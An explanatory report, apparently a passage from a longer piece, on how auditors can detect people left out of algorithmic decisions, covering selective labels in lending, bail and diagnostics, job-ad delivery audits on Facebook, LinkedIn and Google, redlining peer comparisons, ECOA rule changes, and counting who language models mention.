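All nine concern people who are already in the data. An auditor could follow the whole list and never mention that the system has no record of a third of one group. Auditors could fix this by adding a tenth item that covers the system's coverage of each group and the external benchmark they used to measure it.

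## What can be learned about people whose outcomes were never observed?

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who doesn't order a test may never learn that the patient was ill. These people reached the system and got a decision, but because of that decision, no one observed the outcome that would show whether it was right. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data selectively labeled because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) are observed.

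Selective labels can make a fairness test meaningless. Equal opportunity compares approval rates across groups among people who would repay. A lender knows who repays only among the people it approved, and their approval rate is 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured gap is therefore always zero, however many applicants who would have repaid were refused.

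Weighting the approved borrowers to stand in for the refused ones often doesn't help either. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If loan officers refuse everyone of a certain kind, the data include no approved borrowers like them to weight. The paper instead proposes treating near-unanimous refusals as evidence about the missing outcomes, which helps only if the experts are right when they agree.

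### Verification bias

Epidemiologists have known a version of this problem, called verification bias, for decades. In a study of a new medical test, doctors often send only patients who test positive for a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. If researchers then leave out everyone who did not have that examination, they overestimate the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that verification bias is also called referral bias or work-up bias.

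*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 50/75 × 100 = 67 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each of the five missed cancers represents ten. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

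This correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also picked patients with worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsies would overstate how common cancer is among people with normal scans.

A few cases can also change the corrected figure a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study found no missed cases among the patients it followed up, and one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them measured a test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people that verified all of them.

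Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The bias can also distort comparisons between groups. When the favorable decision is to detect and treat an illness, equal opportunity compares a test's sensitivity across groups. If doctors never ordered a biopsy after a normal scan for patients in one group, the scan's measured sensitivity for that group would be 100%, and an auditor would conclude that it worked best for the patients who got the least follow-up.

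### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. It needs decision-makers who differ in leniency and who receive their cases at random. With bail judges, it could work like this:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. She has had 1,000 cases and released 900 people.
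2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. He released 700 of his 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them failed to return to court.
3. Use the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
4. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, so that 700 remain.
5. Count how many of the 700 failed to return.

If the count is 90, the model would have had 30 fewer failures than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. The court assigned cases at random, so the two judges' defendants should have been about equally risky to begin with. The evaluator knows what all 700 did because the lenient judge released them. The comparison holds even if the judges reacted to something missing from the files, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom.

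Contraction can only add detentions to those the most lenient judge ordered. The 100 people she detained stay detained in the comparison, even if the model would have released them, so the result is less reliable when she and the model disagree about whom to detain. An evaluator also can't use it to test a model at a higher release rate than hers, such as 60% if she releases half of all defendants. The method depends on one person's caseload, which may be small, and the evaluator still doesn't know what the 100 detained people would have done if released.

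### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

An evaluator can use differences between judges to estimate outcomes that were never observed. New York City assigns bail judges almost at random to people arrested at the same time and place. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied the city's arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013 in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. Judges released 72% of defendants before trial, and 30% of those released committed pretrial misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested again.

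If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would match the rate for defendants in general. No judge releases everybody, but some release 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues compare each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

For instance, the misconduct rate among released defendants might be 26% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 28% for those who release 80%, and 30% for those who release 90%. If that trend continued, 32 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. A judge who releases 80 of the 100 would see about 22 commit misconduct. The other 10 are among the 20 she detained, so about half of those 20 would have committed misconduct if released.

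The researchers made similar estimates for how misconduct relates to race and to 12 other facts about defendants, such as earlier convictions. They could then compare risk scores for Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning the same answer to whether they would commit misconduct if released:

score = *α* + Δ × (1 if Black, 0 if white) + *φ* × (misconduct potential) + error

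Δ is the racial gap in scores. In a linear model, it is the sum of *Γₖ* × *βₖ* over all inputs. *Γₖ* is how much input *k* differs between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and *βₖ* is that input's weight in the model. If Black defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and the model added 20 points of risk for a conviction, that input would contribute 2 points to the gap.

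A conventional model, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted *Γₖ* from each Black defendant's inputs and refitted the model using their estimates for the whole population. The new model had no racial gap by this measure, and its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) was 12.1% lower.

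Accounting for detained defendants produced all of the gain in accuracy, lowering the error by about 12.5%, but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap and raised the error very slightly. The adjustment nearly eliminated the gap even when the researchers used only released defendants. In New York, the missing outcomes mattered much more for accuracy than for this measure of fairness. An evaluator can't assume the same elsewhere, since Kallus and Zhou showed that selection can make a model unfair if the selection misrepresents one group more than another.

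The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. The second assumption is harder to accept, because nearly every judge detains the last 10% or 15% of defendants. If those defendants are much more likely to commit misconduct than the trend suggests, the estimates are too low. Arnold and colleagues got similar results with other ways of extending the trend, but none of them could use data from a judge who releases everyone.

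A court might also be unable to use the corrected model. It is designed to treat Black and white defendants' records differently, which could itself count as discrimination under US law. Arnold and colleagues call its legal standing unclear.

### Accepting some people at random

An organization can avoid extrapolation by accepting a small random share of the people it would normally turn away. In the example below, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, it lends to 50 people chosen at random from those it would otherwise refuse.

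| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the usual way | 700 | 500 |
| Of those, repaid | 630 | 450 |
| Refused | 300 | 500 |
| Repaid, out of 50 random loans | 20 | 30 |
| Estimated good borrowers among the refused | 120 | 300 |
| Good borrowers approved in the usual way | 630 / 750 = 84% | 450 / 750 = 60% |

Approved borrowers in both groups repay 90% of the time, so the lender's ordinary records show no difference. The random loans show that the lender turns away a far larger share of good borrowers in group B. Even with only 50 random loans per group, the margins of error put the share of good borrowers who are approved at roughly 80–89% in group A and 55–66% in group B. The calculation is the same as in inverse probability weighting, except that the lender set the probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them.

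The German company Kreditech did something similar with small consumer loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 59,593 applications, of which the company accepted 39,579 and refused 18,047. Kreditech gave the other 1,967 applicants loans without scoring them, and they defaulted 1.7 times as often as borrowers it had accepted in the usual way.

That difference is the main cost. If ordinary borrowers defaulted 20% of the time, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 1,967 loans would have produced about 275 extra defaults. Most of these applicants would probably have got a loan anyway, since Kreditech accepted about 69% of the people it scored. If the other 31% account for all the extra defaults, they defaulted more than three times as often as ordinary borrowers. The company would have learned as much about refused applicants from far fewer loans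 if it had drawn only from them, as in the example above.

Randomly approved loans are valuable because lenders otherwise test their models on people those models already scored well. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used randomly approved microloans to check several ways of accounting for refused applicants. It found that tests on accepted borrowers overstate a model's performance and can be misleading about which correction works.

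Lenders often use reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those guesses to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this could improve models only modestly, and that correcting the evaluation helped more. Their evaluation method starts with prior beliefs about how likely each refused applicant is to default, draws many possible sets of outcomes, and measures the model's performance across them. They estimate that using it to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. A lender could run a small random trial once to set the method's prior beliefs.

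The ethics of lending at random depend on how the loans affect the people who get them. In the worked example, 50 people who would otherwise have had no loan got one they could repay. Another 50 defaulted, which may have left them with debts and a worse credit record. A lender could limit the harm by keeping the random loans small and absorbing the losses itself.

Random checks are harder to defend in a court, where releasing someone dangerous puts others at risk, or in a hospital, where a biopsy can injure a healthy patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* accepts that giving every patient the same definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. In one study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. The researchers watched the other 74 for later signs of a clot. Watching patients is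 safer, but using a weaker check for people with negative results can make the scan look more accurate than it is.

### Fairness over many rounds of decisions

Lenders decide repeatedly, and each decision affects both the applicant's finances and the data for the next model. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study a lender that fills in refused applicants' outcomes with predictions and uses them to monitor fairness. For a measure that compares the share of each group able to repay, they show that

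measured gap = true gap + (*r*_A × *ε*_A − *r*_B × *ε*_B)

where *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses and *ε* is how far the predictions overestimate repayment among those people.

Suppose 80% of group A and 70% of group B can repay a loan, a true gap of 10 points. The lender refuses half of group B and overestimates the repayment rate of those it refuses by 20 points, while its predictions for group A are right on average. The error raises group B's estimated rate by 10 points, so the measured gap is zero. An algorithm trained to minimize the measured gap may therefore learn to exploit errors in its own predictions.

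The researchers designed an algorithm that also penalizes large differences between the people it accepts and those it refuses. The penalty leads it to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, which improves its predictions about similar people. They tested it in a simulation where borrowers' credit scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted. Four existing algorithms, three of them designed to satisfy fairness or other constraints, left equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points. The new one reduced the gap to 5 points or less, about the same as an algorithm given everyone's true outcome.

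The new algorithm also earned less than one designed only for profit. From a starting balance of 1,000 units, the simulated lender averaged about 1,250 with the new algorithm and about 1,625 with the other. In a second simulation, of admission to a school program, no algorithm met the target of a 5-point gap in the share of students able to pass an exam. The new algorithm's gap was 12 points, the same as for the algorithm given the true outcomes.

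The guarantees hold only if each group responds to decisions in the same way over time and anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. Real lenders rarely meet the second condition, because they usually have a firm cut-off. When the researchers made their algorithm always refuse the least promising applicants, the gap in the lending simulation stayed at about 5 points, so a mild violation may not matter much.

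### Using outside knowledge about untested patients

When testing people at random would be wrong, facts from other sources can narrow the range of possible outcomes for untested people. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) do this for breast cancer in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, using records of 54,746 women aged 45 or under from UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those.

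The records alone are consistent with any rate of cancer among the untested women, from none to all of them. But national statistics suggest a rate of about 2% for the whole group. Of the 51% who were tested, 3% had cancer, which is about 1.5% of the whole group. The remaining 0.5% must come from the untested 49%, so about 1% of untested women have cancer. Balachandar and colleagues call this use of the overall rate a prevalence constraint.

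The total doesn't show which untested women are at risk, so the researchers add an "expertise constraint". They assume that doctors and patients mostly decide on tests according to risk, and that certain traits affect testing only through risk. Height, for example, may be related to a woman's risk of cancer, but it shouldn't affect which of two women with the same risk gets a mammogram. They don't make this assumption for race, poverty, genetic risk or age, which can affect access to testing. The model can then estimate where testing departs from risk. The researchers found that women with high genetic risk had fewer tests than their risk warranted, perhaps because their doctors didn't have the genetic information.

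The researchers checked the model on some untested women who came back after the ten years. Of the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. When the researchers fitted the model without the prevalence constraint, it wrongly predicted that risk eventually falls with age. Britain doesn't routinely invite women under 50 for screening, so younger women who get a mammogram tend to have an unusual reason for one.

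This is good evidence that the model ranks untested women sensibly, although those who returned may differ from those who didn't. The estimated level of risk depends more on the national figure. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, and if they are healthier than the general population, a constraint of 2% would make the model overestimate the risk of cancer among the untested. The model can allow for some uncertainty in the figure, but it can't detect that the figure describes a different population.

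### Finding a better model without knowing the missing outcomes

Sometimes a regulator only needs to know whether an organization could replace its model with a fairer one that is at least as accurate. Under US employment law, for example, an employer may have to give up a selection procedure if an alternative would serve its purposes with less discriminatory effect. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an evaluator can sometimes determine whether such a model exists without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing.

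They describe each model by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' rates of favorable decisions. A model is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other model using the same information does better on one of these three measures without doing worse on another.

To test a lender's current model, the evaluator fills in every missing outcome in the model's favor. Among applicants whose outcomes are missing, the evaluator assumes that those the model would refuse would have defaulted and that those it would approve would have repaid. The current model then makes no errors on these cases. If another model still has lower error rates for both groups and no larger difference in approvals, the true outcomes can only increase the other model's advantage.

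This can happen because the known outcomes may reveal mistakes. If 30 of 40 approved borrowers with the same profile defaulted, refusing all 40 would have avoided 30 errors and caused 10, no matter what the refused applicants would have done. When the current model fails the test, Liu, Molinari and Velez can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes.

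Passing the test proves much less, only that the current model would be on the frontier under at least one set of missing outcomes, possibly a very unlikely one. The test also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. It needs some observed outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of person, so an evaluator couldn't use it where a lender had always refused people with a certain profile.

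With stronger assumptions, the evaluator can estimate the whole frontier using any measure of accuracy or fairness. Outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded traits, and every kind of person must have had some chance of having their outcome observed. The researchers warn that the first assumption may fail if decision-makers used unrecorded information from interviews or documents. They have not yet applied either approach to real data.

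### People who never applied

All of these methods start from people whose cases came up for a decision. The New York study covers defendants whom police had arrested and brought to court, and Kreditech could lend at random only to people who had applied for a loan. In the lending simulation, people who are refused a loan return to the pool and may be considered again, whereas a real applicant may give up after one refusal.

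In the earlier lending example, the random loans showed that the lender approved 450 of the 750 good borrowers in group B who applied, or 60%. If another 250 good borrowers in that group never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal, the true figure is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Lending to every refused applicant would not reveal these 250 people, because they never applied.

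## How can an audit find people who were never shown an offer or never mentioned?

Some people may never apply for a job or a loan because nobody showed them the offer. The employer or lender has no record of them, but an outside auditor can often detect their absence. The auditor can place an advertisement and check who was shown it, or prompt a language model and check whom it mentions. The auditor then compares those people with everyone who could have been shown the advertisement or mentioned, so the finding depends on how the auditor defines that larger group.

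### Why fewer women saw an ad for science careers

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website that offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. The site ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women aged 18 and over. Men saw the ad 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, so men got 28% more views. Among people aged 35–44, men got 45% more. The gap in people reached was probably wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did.

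Women clicked on 0.17% of views and men on 0.13%, so an algorithm that had learned who clicks should have favored women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the most likely cause was price. When someone loads a page, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and ranks them by their bids and how relevant it expects each ad to be. Other advertisers compete hard for young women, perhaps because women make many household purchases. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women on average, and the difference was largest at ages 25–44. The website set the same maximum bid for both sexes, at first 20 cents a click, so it probably lost auctions for women more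 often than auctions for men.

Suppose the website bids 20 cents in five auctions for men and five for women. All the ads are equally relevant, and the winner pays the highest rival bid.

| | Highest rival bids, in cents | Auctions won | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 | 4 | 13.75 cents |
| Women | 12, 15, 22, 25, 30 | 2 | 13.5 cents |

Men see the ad twice as often as women, but the website can't tell from its bills that women cost more to reach, because it pays only when it wins an auction. The same thing happened in the real campaign, where the average click cost 12.1 cents for both sexes. The advertiser had no record of prices in the auctions it lost, much as a bank has no record of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

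The researchers couldn't observe the auctions, and they tested only one ad on Facebook. Smaller tests on Google's ad network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women. On Instagram, women accounted for 1,560 of 11,155 views, but men there were more likely to click, so price may not have been the only cause. The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance on Facebook by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the ads because its anti-discrimination rules prohibited job ads aimed at one sex.

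### Running ads in pairs

A single ad can't show whether an imbalance in who sees it comes from the platform's choices, rival advertisers or who happened to be online. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Competition and time of day then affect all the ads alike, so a difference in who sees them must come from how the platform and its users respond to their content.

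The researchers spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an 85% female audience, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached a 75% Black audience. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the location Facebook reported. They couldn't classify the roughly 10% of views that came from outside these areas.

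To find out whether users' reactions caused the imbalance, the researchers made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could read the picture. Facebook still delivered ads with stereotypically male and female images to different audiences, which suggests that it classified the images automatically. The researchers also varied one ad's daily budget from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55% male at very low budgets to under 45% male at high ones, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach.

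Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired jobs that have similar requirements but are at employers or in industries with different shares of women. They did this because US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job really requires. If an audit compared ads for lumber workers and cashiers, Facebook could reply that the jobs need different qualifications and that it shows each job to suitable people.

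| Job | Ad expected to reach more men | Ad expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | A car dealership (18% women in the industry) | A jewelry store (62% women in the industry) |

If a platform considered only qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair with three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant difference that matched the existing imbalance between the workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of nine did show a significant difference. It was barely significant, and the researchers report that it ran opposite to the direction they expected. With nine tests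 at the 95% confidence level, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so the LinkedIn result could easily be due to chance.

The test for each pair is

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women who saw each ad, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of views, and *s* is the share of women in both audiences combined. A *Z* beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54.5%) and 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad (49.2%), so *Z* is 1.6. The gap would have had to be about 6.5 percentage points to count. LinkedIn may therefore have had a smaller imbalance that the trial was unable to detect.

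Facebook lets advertisers aim for the most viewers instead of the most applicants. When the researchers chose the most viewers, the gaps shrank, but a gap remained in at least two of the three trials for each job, so an advertiser's wish for applicants can't fully explain the imbalance.

Researchers can use the paired design without knowing how many qualified women were online, because that number is the same for both ads. But the design can't detect a shortage of women that affects both ads equally. If half the qualified people online were women and both ads reached audiences that were 30% female, the test would show no difference. The design also covers only people with accounts, and about 12% of the voters whose names the researchers uploaded matched a LinkedIn user.

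European equality bodies have also examined Facebook's job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's Défenseur des droits also ruled against Facebook (HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*), but Meta disagreed with that decision.

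### Correcting the balance can reach fewer people

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to balance the delivery of housing ads by sex and estimated race. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee the system until June 27, 2026. Meta measures what it calls variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the audience's recent ad views − group's share of this ad's views|

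The benchmark is based on all the ad views by people in the target audience over the previous 30 days. If men and women each account for half of those views but an ad's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is 10%. People who seldom use Facebook hardly affect the benchmark, and people without an account don't affect it at all.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system 36 times by running two copies of the same ad and labeling one as a housing ad, which turned the correction on. They measured race in half the tests and sex in the other half. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it did much less. An ad for a hair product got 60–65% of its views from Black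 users with no correction, 55–60% when labeled as a job or credit ad, and about 43% when labeled as a housing ad.

The correction also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both groups saw it less than before. The variance formula doesn't measure these losses because it compares only the groups' shares. It also counts views instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad seen once each by 100 men and 100 times by one woman would get a perfect score on the measure for sex.

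Advertisers can try to fix the imbalance by giving each group its own budget, but this can exclude people whose group the platform doesn't know. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because each made up half the state's population. In a campaign designed to get as many clicks as possible, men received 55% of the views for which Google had inferred the viewer's sex.

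Google labels users it doesn't classify as male or female "unknown". These users are more likely to be non-binary, or to be poor, because people with less money tend to leave fewer traces online. Separate campaigns for men and women would never reach them, and Google doesn't let advertisers target them on their own. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated campaigns for one sex alone with campaigns for the other sex plus unknown users.

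| Campaign for clicks | Men's share of views with a known sex | Reaches unknown users |
|---|---|---|
| Original, aimed at everyone | 55.0% | Yes |
| Aimed at one sex plus unknown users | 54.7% | Yes |
| Aimed at one sex only | 52.2% | No |

In this campaign, the agency got a clearly better balance only from ads that left unknown users out. When ads included them, the improvement from 55.0% to 54.7% was well within the margin of error. The researchers call including unknown users a useful middle ground, mainly because it cost less than targeting each sex alone.

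### Comparing a lender with its peers

Auditors of lenders can look for missing applicants without placing any ads. US bank examiners look for redlining, which means avoiding neighborhoods because of their residents' race. Rata Associates' *What a Fair Lending Exam Actually Asks For* explains that examiners compare where a lender does business with the areas it could reasonably serve and with what other lenders in the same market did. For mortgages, public data show how many applications each lender received from each neighborhood.

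The figures below are invented.

| | The bank | Similar lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| From mostly minority neighborhoods | 60 | 1,800 |
| Share | 6% | 18% |

If the bank approves 80% of applications from every neighborhood, a fairness test on its decisions finds no disparity. But if 18% of its 1,000 applications had come from minority neighborhoods, as at its peers, it would have received 180 of them instead of about 60. Chance alone would rarely explain a gap of more than about 25. The comparison doesn't identify the roughly 120 missing applicants, and some of them may have got a mortgage elsewhere. Examiners would still need to find out why they didn't come to this bank, for instance by checking where it has branches and advertises.

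The result depends on which lenders count as similar. If the bank persuaded examiners to compare it with lenders that get 8% of their applications from these neighborhoods, only 20 would be missing. If 35% of the area's households live in minority neighborhoods, perhaps every lender is neglecting them, and a comparison between lenders would miss it. A comparison with all households could instead overstate the number missing, because people in those neighborhoods may be less likely to be looking to buy a home.

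Banks are easier to examine in this way because they must publicly define the areas they serve. ABA Banking Journal (2024) gives this as one reason the Justice Department historically focused its redlining cases on banks. A bank's own map sometimes leaves out minority neighborhoods.

### The law on discouraging applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating against applicants because of protected traits, which now include race, sex and age. Since 1975, the regulation that implements it has also prohibited statements that would discourage a reasonable person, because of such a trait, from applying. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in a case against the lender Townstone Financial that this protection could cover people who hadn't yet applied.

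The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) has since narrowed this provision. It still protects prospective applicants, but only from statements that show an intent to discriminate, not from statements that just give a bad impression. Encouraging one group to apply doesn't count as discouraging people outside the intended audience, so a lender that advertises only in white neighborhoods would probably not break this provision just by doing that.

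The new rule also rejects disparate-impact claims under the Act. These are claims that a neutral policy is unlawful because it harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. A shortfall like the bank's 120 applications is therefore weaker evidence under the Act than before, although it could still support a case that the bank avoided those neighborhoods on purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages, does allow disparate-impact claims.

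*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, objects that the rule weakens the ban on discouragement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects lenders' compliance staff to welcome the rule because they had struggled to turn the broad old standard into procedures. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

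### Who appears in stories and recommendations

A language model can leave people out of the stories it writes and the experts it recommends. An auditor can measure this by sending the model many prompts that don't mention race or gender and counting who appears.

Shieh and colleagues took this approach in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). When a prompt gave no character power over another, the models largely omitted minority groups. When a prompt involved unequal power, these groups appeared far more often in the subordinate role, and often as stereotypes. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its results may not describe current systems. But the distinction between the two kinds of prompt matters for any audit, because a simple count of appearances can hide an omission.

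Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population. An auditor asks an AI system for 1,000 stories about an excellent student and 1,000 about an excellent student who helps a struggling one.

| Role | Characters | From the group |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent student, alone | 1,000 | 10 |
| Excellent student who helps | 1,000 | 10 |
| Struggling student | 1,000 | 280 |
| All | 3,000 | 300 |

The group makes up 10% of all characters but only 1% of the excellent students. The auditor has to count each role separately to see that the model almost never writes about a successful member of the group.

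When a system recommends real people, the auditor can compare their names with a list of those who might have been included. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined differences by gender, race and country. It asked language models for 50 real scholars in a field such as machine learning, each with a famous paper, and repeated each request at three times of day because answers vary.

Some of the names a model gives may not belong to real people. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list scholars' co-authors. One answer offered five names as an example of what a search might return and told the user to verify them, while others gave no names and suggested looking in academic databases. An auditor who counted invented people could conclude that a model represents a group well when it has recommended none of the group's real members.

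An auditor could avoid invented names by drawing up a roster of real people and checking which of them the model mentions. This can show who on the roster is never mentioned, but to learn who gets recommended in their place, the auditor has to collect every name in the answers. When *Who Gets Named* (2026) sent 120 prompts, in several markets and languages, to models that look up sources before answering, a roster captured only 0.5% of the individuals' names in the answers. The study therefore also used software to find personal names in the text and separate them from places and from things named after people.

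### How the benchmark can change the verdict

A benchmark can be independent and accurate but still wrong for the question. Suppose an auditor compares five groups across 1,000 stories that a model wrote, each about an engineer. One group makes up 8% of the engineers in the stories (80 of 1,000), 12% of the population and 5% of real engineers.

| Benchmark | Expected share | Verdict on 8% |
|---|---|---|
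| General population | 12% | A third too low |
| People who do the job | 5% | 60% too high |
| Equal shares for the five groups | 20% | 60% too low |

All three calculations are correct, but they suit different purposes. The general population is a good comparison for a public service that everyone may use, as in the state agency's campaign, and for the science-careers ad, since people don't need to be scientists to read about becoming one. For a job that requires a license, license holders are a better comparison. Equal shares make sense if the aim is for readers from every group to see themselves equally often, but they would greatly over-represent very small groups.

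Auditors need to be particularly careful with the qualified pool because earlier exclusion may have shaped it. If fewer women become engineers partly because fewer of them see ads for engineering careers, a platform could show those ads mostly to men and still match the existing workforce exactly. In their 2021 study, Imana and colleagues used the difference between two workforces to predict what a biased platform would do, then checked whether the platform did it, which avoided treating the existing workforce as the standard.

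An auditor should choose the benchmark before seeing the results and explain why it fits. Otherwise, someone who wanted a particular verdict on the model's engineers could pick the row of the table that supports it. Reporting results for more than one benchmark also lets readers who disagree with the choice draw their own conclusions.

### What it means if nobody appears

If a group never appears in a model's answers, the auditor can't conclude that the model always leaves it out. Suppose the group's true rate of appearance is *p* and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that it appears in none of *n* answers is

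(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n*, which is about 3/*n*.

| Answers without the group | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

If a group makes up 1% of the population, a model that represents it in exact proportion will still leave it out of all 100 stories in a sample 37% of the time, so its absence from 100 stories is very weak evidence of a problem. After 1,000 stories without the group, the plausible rate is at most 0.3%, less than a third of the group's share of the population. An auditor testing for the omission of small groups therefore has to plan for thousands of answers.

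The rule applies only to the model and prompts the auditor tested, and it requires independent answers. Names in a single list aren't independent, because a model that has named one scholar will avoid repeating that name and may then name the scholar's colleagues. Three requests for 50 scholars produce 150 names, for which the rule would give a limit of 2%. But if the model returns the same list each time, the auditor has seen only 50 people and has learned very little about whom the model might name in answer to another prompt.

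## Are auditors required to look for excluded people, and should they be?

Bank examiners who investigate redlining already look for people who never applied. Most rules on AI systems don't require auditors to do anything similar. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but only of how it treats applicants. The European Union's AI Act has a rule on representative data that doesn't apply yet. In the United States, a bill that would make companies document gaps in their data has not left committee.

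### New York City's hiring law

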